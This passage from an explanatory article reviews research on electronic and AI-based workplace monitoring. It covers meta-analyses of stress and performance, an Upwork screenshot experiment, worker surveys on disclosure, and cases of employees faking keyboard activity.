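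Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in workplaces and none in laboratories, so the laboratory studies lower the overall average. In one of them, students put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes on camera, whereas a clerk may work under an idle timer for years. The workplace correlation may partly reflect the kind of work being monitored. Most of those studies only compared people who were already monitored with people who were monitored less or not at all, and employers tend to monitor simple, repetitive jobs, which can be stressful without any software.

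It is also unclear whether monitoring causes counterproductive behaviour, such as slacking and breaking rules. Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers see monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate. But some employers probably install monitoring because staff are already breaking rules, which would also produce a correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour.

Feedback seems to worsen workers' reactions to monitoring. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when workers received feedback on their performance, compared with −0.02 when they did not. With feedback, its correlation with job satisfaction fell to −0.31. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only four samples for stress and two for satisfaction. It is still relevant to AI, because software that describes work in sentences could give workers far more feedback than a keystroke counter.

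König (2024), who also worked on the Saarland meta-analysis, reached much the same conclusion in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, a review of the wider research. On average, performance appears unchanged, strain rises a little and attitudes to the job get slightly worse. He suggests that the averages may be small because larger effects cancel each other out (statisticians call this suppression). An idle timer, for example, might make the purchasing clerk start on each invoice sooner but also avoid phoning suppliers. The number of invoices per day could stay the same while more of them went through with the wrong amount. König also told Scientific American that people may briefly work harder under monitoring, then get used to it and return to their normal routine. His review cites growing evidence that even police body cameras don't change officers' behaviour much in the long run.

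### Where monitoring has helped

Monitoring may improve performance in some jobs even though its average effect is zero. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) followed employees over time and found that call quality was higher when they were assessed more often through the monitoring system. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use, especially when they had a target to meet. In the 2020 analysis by Ravid and colleagues, monitoring for safety or administrative reasons correlated at 0.20 with performance on core tasks across ten samples. Scientific American mentions an Australian mining company where brainwave-tracking headbands helped reduce fatigue-related accidents to almost zero.

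In these cases the employer measured something narrow and closely tied to a widely accepted goal, such as saving fuel or keeping tired miners safe. Even then, improving the measure does not always advance the goal. A 2020 study described by Scientific American found that electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their legal hours but more likely to crash. Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic, adjusted medication for patients with chronic conditions and often needed an interpreter, which makes a consultation longer for good reason. The Associated Press reported that her managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients.

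Some workers may also benefit from monitoring. *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move* (Glavin, Bierman and Schieman, 2024) used a new measure of how much people felt watched at work overall, in a national sample of 3,508 Canadian workers. Those who felt more watched also reported more pressure, less autonomy and more violations of their privacy, which together accounted for the whole link between surveillance and psychological distress. These three stressors also lowered job satisfaction, but surveillance had a separate positive link with satisfaction that roughly offset this. Perhaps some people feel safer, or expect the data to show that they do their share. Press accounts of the study tend to report only the stress.

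The Canadian results are associations, so they can't establish which came first. A worker under heavy pressure may pay more attention to how the company monitors them.

### How little of the research concerns screens

Most of this evidence concerns other kinds of monitoring. Neither meta-analysis gives a separate figure for screen capture, because Ravid and colleagues grouped studies by the purpose and target of the monitoring, and Siegel and colleagues by purpose, target, feedback and setting. Screen capture probably makes up a small share of the evidence. Most of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' meta-analysis took place in call centres or laboratories, half date from 2009 or earlier, and the oldest is from 1986. They include studies of data-entry speed, body cameras and the airline captains' fuel use. The Canadian survey asked about surveillance in general so that people in any job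 could answer.

None of the studies in either meta-analysis can have tested the effect of a vision-language model reading employees' screens, because such models became widely available only in 2023. In the 2020 analysis, Ravid and colleagues separated monitoring of a person's work, such as typing speed, from monitoring of the person, such as location or the content of private email. It is unclear which category is nearest to a recorder that photographs the whole screen, because it does both kinds of monitoring.

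Equitable Growth (2024) surveyed American workers and found that those who reported more intensive productivity monitoring also reported more anxiety, more pressure to work faster than they thought safe, and more injuries. Counting the invoices someone processes per hour could well cause the anxiety and pressure. The injuries probably come mostly from physical jobs, so the result as a whole applies better to warehouses than to accounts departments.

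### Freelancers who could leave the monitoring

*The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance* (Kala and Lyons, 2025) reports an experiment that did involve screenshots. Kala, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, and Lyons, of the University of California San Diego, recruited 434 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, for an eight-hour data-entry job. For the first two hours, everyone worked in an online room that sent the client a screenshot and a summary of activity every ten minutes. The researchers then divided the freelancers into a more productive and a less productive half, by how many cells they had filled in correctly, and randomly gave each person one of three messages.

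| First two hours | Message | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More productive | You did well, so you may work without monitoring | Optional |
| More productive | You did well. You may work without monitoring | Optional |
| More productive | You did well, but the monitoring continues | On |
| Less productive | You need to improve, so the monitoring continues | On |
| Less productive | You need to improve. The monitoring continues | On |
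| Less productive | You need to improve, but you may work without monitoring | Optional |

Across all the groups, monitoring had no significant effect on performance, but whether and how the client explained its decision about who was monitored did. Clark's *Digital Monitoring is No Substitute for Engaged Management for Remote Work Success* reports that productive freelancers who could leave the monitoring without being told why produced about 17% less than productive freelancers who stayed under it (press reports round this to "nearly 20%"). Their output did not fall when the client presented the freedom as something they had earned. Among less productive freelancers, those who had to stay under monitoring without being told why produced about 17% less than those allowed to leave it.

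Losing the screenshots probably doesn't explain by itself why the first group of freelancers slowed down. The second group could also work without screenshots, and they kept up their output. The groups differed only in that the second was told it had earned this freedom. If the software had been keeping good workers productive, both groups should have slowed down, unless the praise almost exactly offset the effect of removing the screenshots. Scientific American nevertheless takes the first result as a sign that the software had some benefit.

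It is unclear from the experiment why the explanations affected freelancers' work. A freelancer told that their work is good and no longer needs to be monitored might conclude that the client has stopped caring about the result. They are less likely to think so if the client says monitoring ended because the work is good. Less productive freelancers may have seen unexplained monitoring as suspicion, and explained monitoring as closer to a condition they could meet. Lyons told Clark that managers who want monitoring to raise productivity need to explain clearly why they are or are not monitoring someone.

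The finding is also a limited guide for offices. With equal groups, each message would have gone to only about 72 people, so the true size of the drop is uncertain. The work lasted a day, anyone could count the correct cells, and freelancers on Upwork often work for strangers they will never meet. An employee who has worked for the same manager for years already has a good idea of what an unexplained announcement means. The finding is still useful to employers considering such software because the productive freelancers did not treat freedom from monitoring as a reward. They reported no higher job satisfaction and said they would rather have more pay.

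### What office workers think of being read by AI

Fewer studies have asked office workers about software that draws conclusions about them. In a 2023 study, Vedant Das Swain and colleagues interviewed 28 information workers about scenarios in which AI infers a person's performance or wellbeing from data that devices collect in the background, including computer use. The participants judged each scenario by how it could affect their job, whether it reached into their private life, and whether it would leave them free to work in their own way. They could accept sharing the inferences with certain people if they could first dispute or negotiate what the software had concluded.

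This is close to what Lanuszka, the English accountant, did when she went through her former employer's list of websites one by one in front of the tribunal. Few products seem to give workers that chance before a manager sees the result. Twenty-eight interviews can show what people object to and why, but not how common each view is.

*It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024) combined interviews with Reddit posts by workers in a range of sectors. These workers feared for their health, safety and privacy, and often could not find out how the monitoring systems worked. People who post complaints on Reddit are probably unhappier than most workers, so the study is more useful for explaining resistance to monitoring than for estimating how common it is.

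Monitoring by AI may provoke more resistance than monitoring by a human supervisor. The Canadian legal magazine Slaw reports a Cornell study in which people monitored by AI felt less autonomous and were more likely to resist than those monitored by humans. Most of the participants were in the last of its four experiments, in which 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They objected less to monitoring meant to help them develop than to monitoring meant to evaluate them. Real call-centre workers may not react the same way as people who imagined the job for ten minutes, but the study is useful because few others compare AI with human monitoring.

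In surveys, workers strongly favour disclosure. In September 2026, the technology site TechRadar reported near-unanimous support for a legal duty to disclose AI monitoring (Cawley, 2026, *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI monitoring*). In November, it reported that employees see more tracking software in use and want employers to declare it publicly (Hale, 2026, *Now is the time for employers to be open*). Respondents give up nothing by asking to be told, so near-unanimous support is unsurprising, and it doesn't show how many would accept the monitoring once they knew about it. Companies that sell monitoring or privacy software, such as ExpressVPN, also commission many surveys on this subject and have an interest in the results, so the academic studies deserve more weight.

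Canadian research suggests that many employers do not fully inform workers about monitoring. A survey by researchers in Montreal, summarised by the business school ESCP, found that more than 80% of employees experienced at least one form of electronic surveillance and only 4% considered their employer fully transparent. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, found that 30% of monitored employees had received complete written information. Ontario had recently begun to require a written policy on electronic monitoring, but employees there were no better informed than those elsewhere. Some employers may not yet have complied with the new law, and others may have had policies that employees did not read or that were too general to count as complete.

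### Refusal, faked activity and bargaining

Workers who dislike monitoring can complain, leave, get round it or try to negotiate. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had told the tutors who train its chatbot Grok to install Hubstaff, some of them on their own computers. Hubstaff is one of the nine products whose data sharing Kaplan and colleagues later examined. xAI presented it as a way to get a clearer view of the tutors' daily work. Staff objected in internal messages, and at least one said they would resign. xAI then let people who had asked for a company computer wait until it arrived before installing Hubstaff. This removed the most intrusive part, running the software on personal computers, but the monitoring went ahead. Meta's staff won a similar concession, the 30-minute pause, after a much larger campaign.

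Evasion of monitoring software is harder to study because workers have good reason to hide it. The US bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees of its wealth and investment management business in 2024 after reviewing allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to look as if they were working. Bloomberg found the cases in disclosures to the industry's regulator. The disclosures are brief, so outsiders can't tell how much work the employees had left undone or whether anyone had complained about the quality of their work.

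Simulated activity corrupts the data for everybody. An activity score based on key presses counts fake ones as effort, which makes colleagues who don't cheat look idle by comparison. An analyst using the same log to study how a department works will find events that belong to no task. Checking the screen as well would not settle whether someone is working, because a screen also stays unchanged during a phone call.

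Some employees fake activity even while they are working. A clerk who gets no credit for phone calls, for example, has a reason to look busy during them. The less valid the score, the more reason conscientious employees have to manipulate it. The employer's log then contains both work recorded as idleness and idleness recorded as work, and the employer may respond by recording even more.

Bargaining can remove workers' reason to cheat by letting them change the rule. The clearest examples for office computers come from Germany, where employers must reach works agreements before introducing monitoring software. In the United States, unions have negotiated contract provisions on surveillance and automated management, and Equitable Growth surveyed unionised workers in 2026 about their experiences with these provisions. Such provisions may concern cameras or scheduling software, so their existence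 does not show that any American union has won a limit on screenshots. The Associated Press story about Duong, the pharmacist, advises monitored workers to join with like-minded colleagues, and US labour law protects many of them when they do.

### When workers accept monitoring

The evidence is best for explaining the monitoring to workers. Across 13 samples, Ravid and colleagues found in 2020 that more open monitoring went with better attitudes among workers, with a correlation of 0.24. The correlation with satisfaction was 0.38 in four samples. These studies compared one kind of monitoring with another, which is more useful to an employer who has already decided to monitor than a comparison with no monitoring. The Upwork experiment found that an explanation can affect output as well as mood. The Dais found that 72% of fully informed employees trusted their employer, compared with 54% of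 the others, although employers who explain themselves may also be more trustworthy in other ways. Nobody has established whether explanation reduces stress. Ravid and colleagues found only two samples that tested it, too few to analyse.

Explaining the purpose was also not enough at Meta. The company stated it in the first memo, but employees objected that they could not refuse.

The evidence linking choice to better attitudes is almost as strong. Where workers had some control over how and when they were monitored, the correlation with better attitudes was also 0.24, across ten samples, and they felt that the monitoring was fairer and invaded their privacy less. SSHRC's *Workplace surveillance and remote work*, a brief from Canada's social science funding agency, likewise links control over the collected information to more trust and less stress. The evidence on performance is weak, with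 an estimate of 0.06 from three samples and a confidence interval that runs from a large loss to a large gain. Much also depends on the kind of control. Having a say in when work is sampled gives workers less control than the right to keep a recorder off their computers, and few of the studies seem to have offered that right.

Reactions to monitoring also depend on who can see the data. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) summarises a study in which Wolff, Niessen and colleagues gave 886 people descriptions of workplaces. When managers had access to the data, participants saw a greater invasion of their privacy, were more anxious about being evaluated and accepted the system less. This supports giving task-mining analysts access to the recordings but not supervisors. However, the participants were responding to descriptions, and real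 employees would have to believe that supervisors could not see the recordings.

There is only weak evidence that workers react better when employers state the purpose of monitoring. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27 between worker attitudes and monitoring with no declared purpose, based on three samples totaling 432 people, and the range of plausible values included zero. The correlation was −0.20 when the stated purpose was performance appraisal. Siegel and colleagues also compared monitoring with and without a declared purpose and considered the differences too small to interpret. Employers therefore probably gain little by announcing that they monitor workers to rank them.

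It is plausible that workers accept monitoring that benefits them, but this has hardly been tested in workplaces. Only three samples in the 2020 analysis measured attitudes to monitoring meant for training and development. They averaged 0.20, the only clearly favourable figure for any purpose, but varied so much that the true value could be negative. None of the studies measured whether this kind of monitoring causes stress, and Siegel and colleagues found too few studies of it to test its effect on either stress or satisfaction. The strongest support comes from the 814 people who imagined a call centre.

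Trust in the employer may matter more than any of these features. Brinson, an advertising researcher, found that people with privacy concerns tended to react against monitoring, and that those who reacted more strongly were less satisfied with their jobs. But trust in the employer was more strongly linked to favourable attitudes to monitoring than this resistance was to unfavourable ones. An employer can add an explanation or a pause button in a week, but trust takes longer to build. A company that exposes its recordings to the whole workforce, as Meta did, will find it harder to get employees to consent to another recording tool.
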